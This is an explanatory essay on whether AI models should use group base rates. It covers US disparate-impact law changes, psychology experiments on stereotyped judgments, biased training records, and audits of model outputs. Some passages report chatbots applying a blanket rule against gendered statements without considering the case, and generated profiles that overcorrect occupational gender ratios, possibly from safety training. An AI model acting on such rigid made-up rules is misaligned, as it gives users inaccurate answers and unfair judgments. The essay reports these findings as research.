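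Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Under the statute, a worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. National Law Review (2026) reports that the statute covers AI hiring tools in the same way as any other selection method. It can therefore apply to models that never receive anyone's race or sex, because their scores can still differ greatly between groups.

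In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". As of 30 September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had stopped investigating cases based solely on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department did the same in July 2026 and will now treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)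 describes a final rule in which the health department also dropped the standard.

The administration set out its legal argument in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued in June. The office argues that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to balance their numbers. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The office concludes that disparate impact should count only as evidence of probable intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It regards aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.

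On that reading, a hiring model that predicts performance reasonably well and never uses race would be hard to challenge, however large the gap between groups. The office's argument rests on a principle close to the one in *Manhart*, that the law guarantees equal treatment to each person rather than equal results to groups. That principle excludes Hellman's concern about the source of a difference in test scores. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a published reply that the office misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026).

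Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII. The EEOC has also moved to withdraw its 1978 guidelines on employment tests, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Meanwhile, some states have written disparate impact into their own laws.

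Federal lending rules now differ by product. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed disparate impact from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw its own rules and leave the matter to the courts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) warns that mortgage lenders remain exposed. A bank that used one credit model for mortgages and car loans could therefore face a federal disparate-impact claim over the mortgages but, on the CFPB's reading of the law, not over the car loans.

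## The argument that a model of human judgment must accept human bias

Courts, lenders and employers want predictions so that they can make decisions, and the dispute about base rates there is mostly about accuracy and fairness. Other systems have a different purpose. A chatbot has to work out what people mean, and some researchers use language models to simulate the people who answer surveys. For systems like these, there is another argument for keeping base rates:

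1. A model of human judgment should match human judgment.
2. Human judgment uses group base rates.
3. So a model of human judgment must use group base rates.

A stronger version of the argument replaces "group base rates" with "human bias", which also covers prejudices that are not true of anyone. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan came close to this version in their 2016 draft, where they held that nobody can use language meaningfully without human bias.

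### What "match" can mean

Someone who builds a model to match human judgment may want it to predict what people will say, to understand their language, or to judge as well as they do. The argument works differently for each aim.

Suppose a researcher wants to predict how English people will describe the French. If the English have a mistaken view of the French, a model that gives a fairer description has made a bad prediction. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) uses this example and defines bias in a simulation as systematic inaccuracy in how it represents a group. By that definition, a simulated prejudice is not a bias if the real people have it. The argument succeeds here, but it applies only to predicting what people will say. For that task, the model has to reproduce both people's use of base rates and their refusals to use them. It does not have to use the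 same rates when somebody asks it for its own estimate.

Understanding language requires knowing people's assumptions, but not sharing them. In a well-known riddle, a father dies in a car accident and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother. A program that had no information about people's expectation that surgeons are men could solve the riddle easily, but it couldn't explain why anyone finds it hard. A program that made the same assumption might fail to solve it, as happened in 1985 to one of the psychologists whose experiments are described below.

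The argument fails if the aim is to judge as well as people do. A program can read X-rays as well as a radiologist without missing the same tumours. When base rates help people to be accurate, that accuracy is a reason for a model to use them too, and the fact that people use them adds no further reason. A model that copies people when base rates mislead them will judge less accurately.

All of this assumes that people do use group base rates, and the experiments on that point give mixed results.

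### What people say about Jonathan and Elizabeth

Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, introduced volunteers to two people, Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The volunteers rated who was the doctor from −3 (definitely Jonathan) to 3 (definitely Elizabeth). They also took an Implicit Association Test on the two names and the two jobs. A score of zero is neutral, and a negative score means the volunteer paired Jonathan with "doctor" more easily.

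Most of the 574 volunteers said that Jonathan and Elizabeth were equally likely to be the doctor. The average rating was −0.30, about half a standard deviation from neutral. The average association score, based on reaction times, was −0.43, or 1.14 standard deviations from neutral. So the same people mostly declined to use the base rate in their answers, even though their reaction times followed it closely.

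Cao and Banaji then told some volunteers that Jonathan was the doctor and others that Elizabeth was. The ratings moved almost to the ends of the scale, at −2.42 and 2.64. The association scores moved much less. Three more experiments used other pairs of names, including two invented ones, Lapper (a man) and Affina (a woman), and finally a pair of men:

| Pair and jobs | Volunteers | Score if the first person is the doctor or scientist | Score if the second person is | Difference |
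|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan and Elizabeth; doctor and nurse | 574 | −0.43 | −0.20 | 0.23 |
| Richard and Jennifer; scientist and artist | 808 | −0.29 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| Lapper and Affina; doctor and nurse | 659 | −0.33 | −0.16 | 0.17 |
| Matthew and Benjamin; scientist and artist | 1,417 | −0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Whenever the pair was a man and a woman, the average score still favoured the man after volunteers learned that the woman was the doctor or scientist. When both people were men, the scores followed the facts. Cao and Banaji conclude that implicit beliefs are relatively impervious to facts that contradict a stereotype.

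The last column, however, shows that the facts moved the associations at least as much for the mixed pairs as for the two men. The scores for the mixed pairs started between −0.29 and −0.43, while the score for the two men started at 0.03, so a similar shift was enough to cross zero only for the men. This suggests that the associations behaved like a strong prior meeting weak evidence, although the evidence was conclusive.

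It is also unclear whether these associations are judgments. If asked which of the two was the doctor, the volunteers would have answered correctly. The associations may still affect behaviour. Cao and Banaji cite an experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales in which association scores predicted a preference for hiring men for a mathematical task. A model should therefore ignore the associations when predicting people's stated answers, but may need them to predict whom people hire.

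### Condemning a judgment that one also makes

In their later study using the surgery question, Cao and colleagues compared people's own estimates with their opinion of somebody else's. They told 199 people that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and 93% answered that the two were equally likely to be doctors. The participants then read that "person X" had said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this remark for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence on scales from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.28, or 1.22 standard deviations below the neutral point of 4.

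In another experiment, 402 participants could each give person X any part of 30 cents and keep the rest. They gave an average of 4 cents if X had favoured the man and 10 cents if X had called the two equally likely, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. About 65% gave nothing when X had favoured the man, compared with 31% when X had called the two equally likely. In a further study, participants spent some of their own money to punish someone for favouring the man.

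The disapproval depended on the job. Cao and colleagues asked 604 other people about a man and a woman who had both carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete. At least a third of them agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker, and they rated person X only slightly below neutral, at about 3.5 or higher. Differences in base rates cannot fully explain this, because the share of women among American butchers is similar to the share among doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that the job's status may matter, or how strong the norm is that women should have equal access to it.

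Cao and colleagues measured people's own beliefs by asking for numerical estimates. In one experiment, participants estimated how likely the man and the woman were to be the doctor, learned that one of them had performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what share of doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could calculate what Bayes' rule implied for each participant. Another experiment, with 348 people, asked about a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom had spoken to air traffic control.

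| Average probability of being the doctor or pilot | Man | Woman | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery: implied by participants' own beliefs | 87.7% | 72.2% | 15.5 |
| Surgery: participants' answers | 86.4% | 78.0% | 8.4 |
| Air traffic control: implied by participants' own beliefs | 94.0% | 63.1% | 30.9 |
| Air traffic control: participants' answers | 89.7% | 67.8% | 21.9 |

Cao and colleagues stress how close the answers are to Bayes' rule, and each figure is within six points of the one above or below it. But people argue about the gap between the man and the woman. In the surgery case, participants used the base rate, but less than a statistician would have, and reported only a little over half of the gap that their own beliefs implied.

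The 348 people who answered the pilot question then answered the original surgery question. Of these, 79% said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. They rated person X at 3.29, still below neutral. Even the participants who gave X the lowest possible rating on every scale had put the man's chance of being the pilot about 10 points above the woman's.

Jack Cao says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Social Judgments Reveal a Tension Between Morals and Statistics* that people's behaviour may be further from their values than they think. There are less damning explanations for the results. Up to about two fifths of the participants in the surgery experiment thought that no nurse ever operates. For anyone who believes that, "equally likely" is the correct answer and person X is mistaken. The researchers partly dealt with this by running a version in which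 the two jobs swapped roles, and got the same result.

Cao and colleagues also suggest that participants may have been applying Bayes' rule to person X. Suppose a tenth of people are sexist, and 60% of them would make X's remark, compared with 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 people, 60 sexists and 45 others would make the remark, so someone who makes it is slightly more likely than not to be sexist. That could explain why participants thought less of X, but not why they rated the remark as inaccurate, since a speaker's motives don't affect whether a probability is correct.

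### Relevant rates ignored, irrelevant rates used

People often make too little use of base rates. In a 1973 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people short personality sketches and said they had drawn them at random from a file on 100 engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that the file contained 30 engineers, and others that it contained 70. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch describes an engineer are 5.4 times as high for the file with 70. If people with the first file put the probability that a sketch describes an engineer at 50%, people with the second should put it at about 84%. The average answers were 50% and 55%.

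The usual explanation is that people judge by resemblance. If a man who likes mathematical puzzles sounds like an engineer, they call him one, however few engineers there are. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, note that textbooks treated this as leading evidence of human irrationality, but that there is now a large and very controversial body of research on when people use base rates. The surgery experiments are part of the evidence that people can use base rates well. Their design may have helped, because participants had to state the base rate just before they needed it. The share who said the man was more likely to be a doctor rose from 7% to 20% when the pilot questions came first.

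Neglecting base rates doesn't reliably protect disadvantaged groups either. In *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, it led participants to underestimate women in a mostly male pool of candidates.

People also use group differences when they should not. An earlier series of experiments by the surgery study's team, with 5,138 participants, described a charity that decides whom to invite to an event solely by whether they are a doctor or a nurse. Once a person's job is known, their sex is irrelevant, as in the lottery for doctors' parking permits. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the chance of an invitation at 6.18 for a male doctor and 4.36 for a female doctor, and at 3.70 for a male nurse and 5.58 for a female nurse. Participants made similar errors about race, nationality and age.

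The researchers call this the intrusion of base rates, but the figures for nurses do not fit a simple version of that idea. The charity in the story invites more men than women. If participants had wrongly applied that rate to the nurses, they would have rated the male nurse above the female one, but they did the opposite. They seem to have given lower ratings to people whose gender was unusual for the job.

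The error almost disappeared when the researchers made three changes at once. They stopped saying that more men than women would get invitations, stopped mentioning which jobs men and women usually have, and made it clearer which person each question was about. Male and female nurses then got 4.46 and 4.61, and male and female doctors got 5.76 and 5.51. None of the three changes was enough by itself.

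A model that matched human judgment, including its biases, would give too little weight to base rates in one task, misuse group differences in another, and change its answers when the wording changed. Such a model would be useful for predicting people's judgments but unsuitable for sorting job applications.

### Forbidden base rates

Some people refuse to use a base rate that they accept as correct. Tetlock and colleagues call a statistic a *forbidden base rate* if a statistician would use it without hesitation but its use deeply offends a moral, political or religious community.

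Researchers described an insurance executive to 199 students. In three towns, 10% of houses suffered a fire or break-in each year, and in three others fewer than 1% did. Some students also learned that the high-risk towns were 85% Black, and others that they were 85% white. The researchers had already used a questionnaire about race to classify the students as liberals, moderates or conservatives. On a scale from 1 to 9, liberals who knew that the high-risk towns were mostly Black rated charging every town the same price at 6.6 on average. Every other group averaged about 5 or lower.

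These liberals were no more likely than other students to dispute the risk figures, or to say that equal prices would be better for business in the long run. They said using the figures would be wrong even if the figures were true and using them made money. Conservatives did not become harsher when the high-risk towns were Black.

In the next experiment, 330 people played the part of an insurance agent pricing a policy for a house in a high-risk part of Columbus, Ohio. The company needed $1,000 if it priced by neighbourhood, or $430 if it charged everyone the same. After naming a price, some participants learned that 70% of the people in the high-risk area were Black. Among those told this, 27 of 52 liberals then lowered their price, as did 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals cut their prices by an average of $190 and the other two groups by $22. Nine of the eleven people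 who raised their prices were conservatives. Liberals who had used the neighbourhood rates also became more interested in attending a rally for racial equality or an African American art show, which Tetlock and colleagues interpret as an attempt to cleanse themselves morally.

These participants used a base rate, but some dropped it when they learned that it was connected with race. How many did so depended on their politics. So there may be no single human judgment for a model to match. If half the agents would charge $1,000 and the other half $430, a model that charges the average of $715 matches none of them.

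### The private estimate or the public norm

Most people in the surgery experiments gave one answer when asked for numbers and another when asked whether the man was more likely to be a doctor. A model cannot copy both answers to the same question, so its developers need to decide which one it should copy.

People who say "equally likely" may be stating a rule of conduct rather than estimating a probability, such as "a woman who has operated should not need more proof that she is a doctor than a man does." If they were only reporting probabilities, the status of the job would make no difference, and they would treat butchers like doctors. Someone can follow this rule and still believe that the probabilities differ.

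For prediction, the choice depends on what the model has to predict. A pollster who wants to know how people will answer the surgery question needs the public norm, and a model that gave the Bayesian answer would be wrong about 93% of them. A hospital that wants to know which of its staff will be mistaken for nurses by visitors needs the private estimates, and perhaps the quick associations.

When a model makes its own judgments, neither answer is right just because people give it. The private estimate is closer to the statistics, but participants understated the gap, so a developer who wants accuracy should use Bayes' rule directly. The public norm may be a good rule for how to treat people, but it needs support from arguments such as those about individual treatment and injustice.

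Some chatbots seem to have learned a more rigid form of the public norm. Vitali and Banaji put the surgery question to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and both models answered "equally likely" every time. In ratings of person X made after the pilot questions, the medians on the four scales were 3 or 4 for people, 2 for GPT-4o, and 1, the lowest possible, for Claude. In a version of the game with 30 imaginary cents, Claude gave nothing to the X who favoured the man and 15 cents to the other, while GPT-4o gave each about 15. Both models also condemned X over butchers, firefighters and construction workers, for whom people make an exception.

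Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had used base rates in their own estimates. That seems too harsh for the surgery question, because in other sessions the models had estimated that no nurses operate, which would make X's remark inaccurate. The butcher question is better evidence of hypocrisy, since plenty of people who are not butchers carve up a pig. The models appear to have answered it by applying a rule against gendered statements without considering the case.

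### Altered meanings and moral instruction

In a July 2016 blog post about the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, Bryson gave a different reason for leaving human associations in place. She argued that a program with altered embeddings would use meanings that came from no human culture. This would make it more alien and harder to understand, which could matter if people relied on it to communicate in critical situations.

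The post also raised the question of who would choose the new meanings. Fashion and necessity change languages gradually, and influential editors, academics and bodies such as the Académie française sometimes change them on purpose. People absorb the language they hear, so if they heard enough from machines with altered meanings, their own speech and to some extent their thinking might change. Technology companies would then set norms for everyone else, and most people wouldn't notice. Bryson preferred to use AI to measure a culture's biases, so that people could decide for themselves what to change. According to the post, though, the effect might be good, and it could be an advantage for a machine to be obviously a machine.

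The worry about understanding is easy to overstate, because a program can be perfectly clear when it translates a Turkish sentence as "they are a doctor" or doesn't assume that a surgeon is a man. Confusion is more likely when a program has to interpret other people. If someone writes "my son wants to be a nurse, and his grandfather isn't speaking to him", a program needs to know that nursing is stereotyped as women's work to understand the quarrel. That is a reason to keep the knowledge in the system, but the program doesn't have to speak as if the stereotype were true.

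The worry about companies has become more serious since 2016, but it is no longer clearly a reason to leave models alone. Developers now choose the training text, write the instructions for the people who rate answers, and decide how strongly those ratings shape the model. A company that leaves a stereotype in place is also making a choice, which users may find as hard to notice as a decision to remove one. Bryson's question about whether the law should regulate such choices applies in either case.

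The same post contains material for a reply to the mimicry argument. Bryson points out that children could pick up bias by learning a language, but that adults can also explicitly tell them to treat everyone as equally important. Human judgment comes from both, so a system that learned only the statistics of language would match it badly. A faithful copy must also include the moral instruction.

Cao and Banaji's results limit what this reply can show. Their volunteers had presumably received such instruction, and they followed it in what they said about Jonathan and Elizabeth, but they still had the associations. A faithful copy of these volunteers would have both the rule and the associations. But a developer who is free to choose need not reproduce the associations just because moral education fails to remove them from people.

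### Simulated respondents

The mimicry argument is strongest for simulations of people, and recent studies suggest that training a model to behave well can make it worse at simulating them. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the same developer's version after further training towards answers that people approve of. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made while bargaining, negotiating, deciding whether to trust a seller, or playing repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The base model predicted better in 213 of the comparisons and the trained version in 22.

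The result reversed in simpler situations. The trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and trust games, before players had any history with each other. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the extra training shifts models towards how people ought to behave. The models therefore predict people well when they behave that way, but less well once they begin to retaliate and bear grudges.

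They explain the shift with a standard result about reinforcement learning from human feedback. If π₀(x) is the base model's probability for an answer x, r(x) is the reward that the answer earns, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model, then the best possible trained model gives each answer a probability of

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Suppose a player has just been cheated, and the base model correctly gives a 70% chance that the player will retaliate and a 30% chance that they will cooperate. If cooperation earns 2β more reward, training multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 76%. The model now predicts the answer raters prefer, although people's behavior hasn't changed.

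None of those games involved group membership. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the subject in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, which compares models' answers with people's real answers to large social surveys and to questions about risky choices. When the models answered as respondents, they leaned slightly towards the kinder or more socially approved answer. All the models did so on questions where people want to make a good impression. In the Qwen2.5 family of models, the lean was stronger after instruction training at four of the five sizes compared.

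They also told three models to play selfish and antisocial people. On questions about making a good impression, helping others and avoiding harm, even these characters were no less benevolent than the average human respondent. The models were more polite than the people surveyed, who may already have polished their answers for the survey.

Li and colleagues correct the answers without retraining the model. They ask the question once with a description of the respondent and once without, and then calculate

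P*(a) ∝ P(a | respondent, question) / P(a | neutral, question)^α

where a is an answer and α sets the strength of the correction. If a model gives the kind answer 80% with the description and 90% without it, an α of 0.5 lowers the 80% to 57%, and an α of 1 lowers it to 31%. In their tests, a value of about 0.5 brought one model's answers close to the human ones, and a value of 1 sometimes went too far.

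Direct evidence about race and gender is thinner. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a large replication project by Cui and colleagues, in which the share of published main effects that language models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as these. The drop could arise because models avoid expressing bias, or because published findings on those topics are less reliable. *SimBench* (2025) found that instruction training helped models simulate people on questions where most people agree, but that the benefit disappeared as disagreement grew. The training should therefore do less harm on a question like the surgery one, where nearly everyone gives the same answer, than on insurance prices, where liberals and conservatives disagree.

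Simulations can show less bias than people do on some topics and rely too much on stereotypes on others, so reducing bias does not always make them worse. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants, while the human participants had weaker and less consistent preferences. The 2026 review that cites Cui and colleagues also reports that when a model plays a member of a demographic group, its answers tend to resemble what outsiders expect of the group more than what its members say.

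*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025) compared the biases of simulated people with published findings about real people, and all six predictions it could check matched. Agents based on the much older GPT-3 showed less bias, but mainly because most of them reacted the same way whichever person they were simulating. The paper recommends reducing the biases that do not match real behaviour, because they are harmful and make the simulation less accurate. For the loan applicants, that would mean reducing the models' preference for older men until it was as weak and uneven as the human preference.

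## Whether models learn the true rates or distort them

Accuracy is the main argument for letting a model use group base rates, so the argument covers only the rates that a model gets right. A rate can change at several points between the world and a model's answer. Suppose 700 men and 300 women do a certain job:

| Step | What happens | Share of men |
|---|---|---|
| The world | 700 men and 300 women do the job | 70% |
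| Records | A professional register leaves out 100 of the women, who work part-time | 78% |
| Training set | The web has pages about half the registered men and a quarter of the registered women | 88% |
| Fitted model | A small model blurs the job with others that have more women | 80% |
| Output | The model gives the likeliest answer every time it describes a worker | 100% |
| Later training | Raters reward varied answers | 55% |

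The changes go in both directions, so a final answer close to 70% would not prove that the earlier steps were accurate. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) divides the process more broadly into data collection, model development and deployment, and notes that problems can arise at each stage. The example treats the true rate as fixed, but it can change in response to people's decisions, as in Coate and Loury's model of training.

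### Records that measure the wrong thing

Some records are incomplete. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* describes a city that collected data on potholes through a phone app. People in poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to have smartphones, so the data understated the number of potholes there. Gaps like this are fairly easy to suspect, but a problem is harder to notice when the records are complete and measure something other than what the decision is about.

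Many American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a score without using race, and the hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

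The developers had trained the software to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for need. It predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients' care $4,995. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty poor people have getting to a doctor and lower trust in the health system among Black patients.

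This model understated a real difference between groups, whereas people usually worry that a model will exaggerate one. On average, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more. If the model had reflected the true difference in illness, Black patients would have received more help. The usual calibration check, against cost, would not have revealed the problem.

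Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Of the patients ranked in the top 3% by the model that predicted total cost, 14.1% were Black. The share was 21.0% for the model that predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% for the model that predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

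They also simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model probably couldn't raise it that much, because the simulation used illnesses from the year the software was trying to predict. Doctors made the final decisions about who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the disparity. About 19% of the patients who joined were Black, compared with the 18% expected if the hospital had picked at random from patients with the same scores.

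Adding inputs to a model can make this kind of error worse. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024) reports that the law professor Julian Nyarko and two colleagues trained one model of medical risk on 150 inputs and a simpler one on 128. The simpler model found more patients with high needs and enrolled more Black patients. An extra input can improve a prediction of cost by showing who tends to get treated, but that doesn't help identify who is ill.

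### Records of people whom someone selected

Prejudiced decisions can also affect which cases enter the training set. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* that a model trained on such data can be biased in the opposite direction from the decisions, contrary to what Mayson's phrase "bias in, bias out" suggests.

Suppose the police stop 100 Black people and 100 white people whose recorded details are the same. Half of each group are nervous. Of the nervous people, 50% are carrying something illegal, compared with 10% of the calm ones, so the true rate is 30% in both groups. Officers notice who is nervous but do not record it. They search every Black person but only the nervous white people. They find something illegal on 30 of the 100 Black people and 25 of the 50 white people they search.

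What a model learns from these records depends on what its developers ask it to predict:

| What the model predicts | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search will find something, using only people who were searched | 50% | 30% |
| Whether officers will search the person | 50% | 100% |
| Whether officers will search the person and find something, using everyone who was stopped | 25% | 30% |

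The model in the top row favours the group that the officers treated worse. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. It happens because the white people in the data are unusually suspicious, while the Black people are a fair sample. In symbols, the model's estimate for people with the same recorded details is

estimate = μ + E[U | U ≥ T]

where μ is their true rate, U is the extra risk that officers infer from things they do not record, and T is the level of U at which they decide to search. In the example, the estimate is 30% + 20% for white people and 30% + 0% for Black people. The more prejudiced the officers are, the lower they set T for Black people, and the lower the model's estimate for them becomes.

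The same thing can happen when prejudice reduces the number of people in the data. A manager who is prejudiced against Black applicants may hire only the exceptional ones. A model trained on the performance of the people hired would learn that Black employees do very well and overrate later Black applicants. But a model trained to copy the manager's hiring decisions would reproduce the prejudice.

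To test the theory, Rambachan and Roth used records of more than 350,000 searches that the New York police made between 2008 and 2013. They deleted some searches to create data sets with different degrees of simulated prejudice. As the prejudice increased, models that predicted what searches would find placed fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk, while models that predicted either of the other two outcomes in the table placed more of them there.

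Bias reversal requires honest records of the outcome, so the result would not hold if officers planted or ignored evidence. The decision-makers must also use relevant information that is missing from the data, and their prejudice must consist of applying a different threshold to each group. If the model does not use race, the effect can be in either direction. A reversed bias is still an error. In the example, the model overstates the risk for white people by 20 percentage points.

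The theorem does not refute Mayson's main example, arrest records. These are like the bottom row of the table, because they include a crime only if the police catch somebody, and everyone else counts as not having offended. By this analysis, a model trained to predict arrests should reproduce the prejudice of the police, not reverse it.

### Choices inside the model

In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2021) argues that a model's design contributes to harm along with its data. For example, accuracy for groups with few examples can depend on how long a developer trains the model and whether they use *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that nobody can learn much about any one person in the data. Part of her argument is that changing the design may be easier than correcting the data, because correcting data is expensive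 and requires developers to know in advance which characteristics will cause trouble and to have labels for them.

An experiment on compression gives some support to this argument. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained a model to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. The researchers also trained *pruned* versions, in which they removed 95% of the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training. Developers prune models so that they can run on devices such as phones. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the errors changed by different amounts for men and women:

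| | Men, full model | Men, pruned | Women, full model | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people without blond hair labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Share of blond people missed | 63% | 68% | 19% | 27% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that the false positive rate rose by about 50% for men and 6% for women. This makes the harm to men look larger than it was, because their rate started below 1%. In percentage points, the biggest change in the table is the rise in blond women the model failed to identify as blond. The total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The experiment is good evidence that a design choice can affect groups unequally while hardly changing overall accuracy, but weaker evidence that compression mainly harms the rarer group. *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness* found that compression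 can also worsen measures of bias in language models, but that the effect depends on both the model and the compression method.

The full model already missed 63% of blond men, compared with 19% of blond women. Base rates could explain some of this gap. When a photograph is unclear, "blond" is a better guess for a woman than for a man, so a model that labels people blond only above a cut-off will miss a larger share of blond men. The training objective may also widen the gap. A model could miss every blond man and lose less than one percentage point of overall accuracy, so it gains little by learning to recognise them.

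Models of different sizes can also draw different conclusions from the same information. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) gave nine older language models facts from the notes of 958 French patients, such as their jobs and whether they smoked. They removed gendered wording and asked the models to guess each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), where 4 meant uncertain. Although only 52% of the patients were men, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters leaned strongly towards "male". Its typical distance from the middle of the scale was 2.25 points, compared with 1.65 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Large models with extra medical training leaned slightly further than the models they came from. These comparisons did not control for every other difference between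 the models, but they suggest that a stereotype's strength does not depend only on the facts about the patients.

### From an estimate to an answer

A model can estimate a rate exactly and still produce a distorted set of answers. Suppose a model has correctly learned that 70% of the people in an occupation are men, and somebody asks it 1,000 times for an example of a worker in that occupation. If it always gives the most likely answer, all 1,000 examples will be men, but if it picks each answer at random in proportion to its estimate, about 700 will be.

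Developers can choose something in between by adjusting a setting called *temperature*. A temperature of T raises the odds of one answer over another to the power of 1/T. At a temperature of 1, odds of 7 to 3 in favor of men stay the same. At 0.5, they become 49 to 9, so 84% of the examples are men. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

Always giving the most likely answer makes sense for some tasks. If 70% of workers are men, someone who always guesses "man" for an unknown worker will be right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses "man" at random 70% of the time and "woman" otherwise will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But if a publisher wants pictures of 100 of these workers for a textbook, always choosing "man" would produce 100 pictures of men, when a realistic set would include about 30 women.

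### An audit of generated workers

In 2015, before chatbots became popular, Kay, Matuszek and Munson found that Google's image search exaggerated gender imbalances in occupations. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, compared profiles of American workers from four language models that are now old (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium) with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The profiles covered 41 occupations, and the researchers requested each one separately. They collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model except DeepSeek, which supplied 1,000.

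In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender. The more common gender made up 99% of GPT-4's workers and 89% of Gemini's.

A model that always gave the most likely answer would produce uniform profiles like these, but if its estimates were accurate, it would never turn a minority into a majority. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the generated workers belonged to the gender that is the minority in the real workforce. Women were that minority in 20 of these cases. For example, women are 23% of American chefs but were between 59% and 100% of the generated chefs. They are 20% of software developers but were 85% of those in Gemini's profiles. Either the models' estimates were wrong or later training had changed their answers. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect overcorrection in safety training, which is plausible for Gemini because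 Google had already overcorrected an image generator. But they observed only the final answers, so they could not test this explanation.

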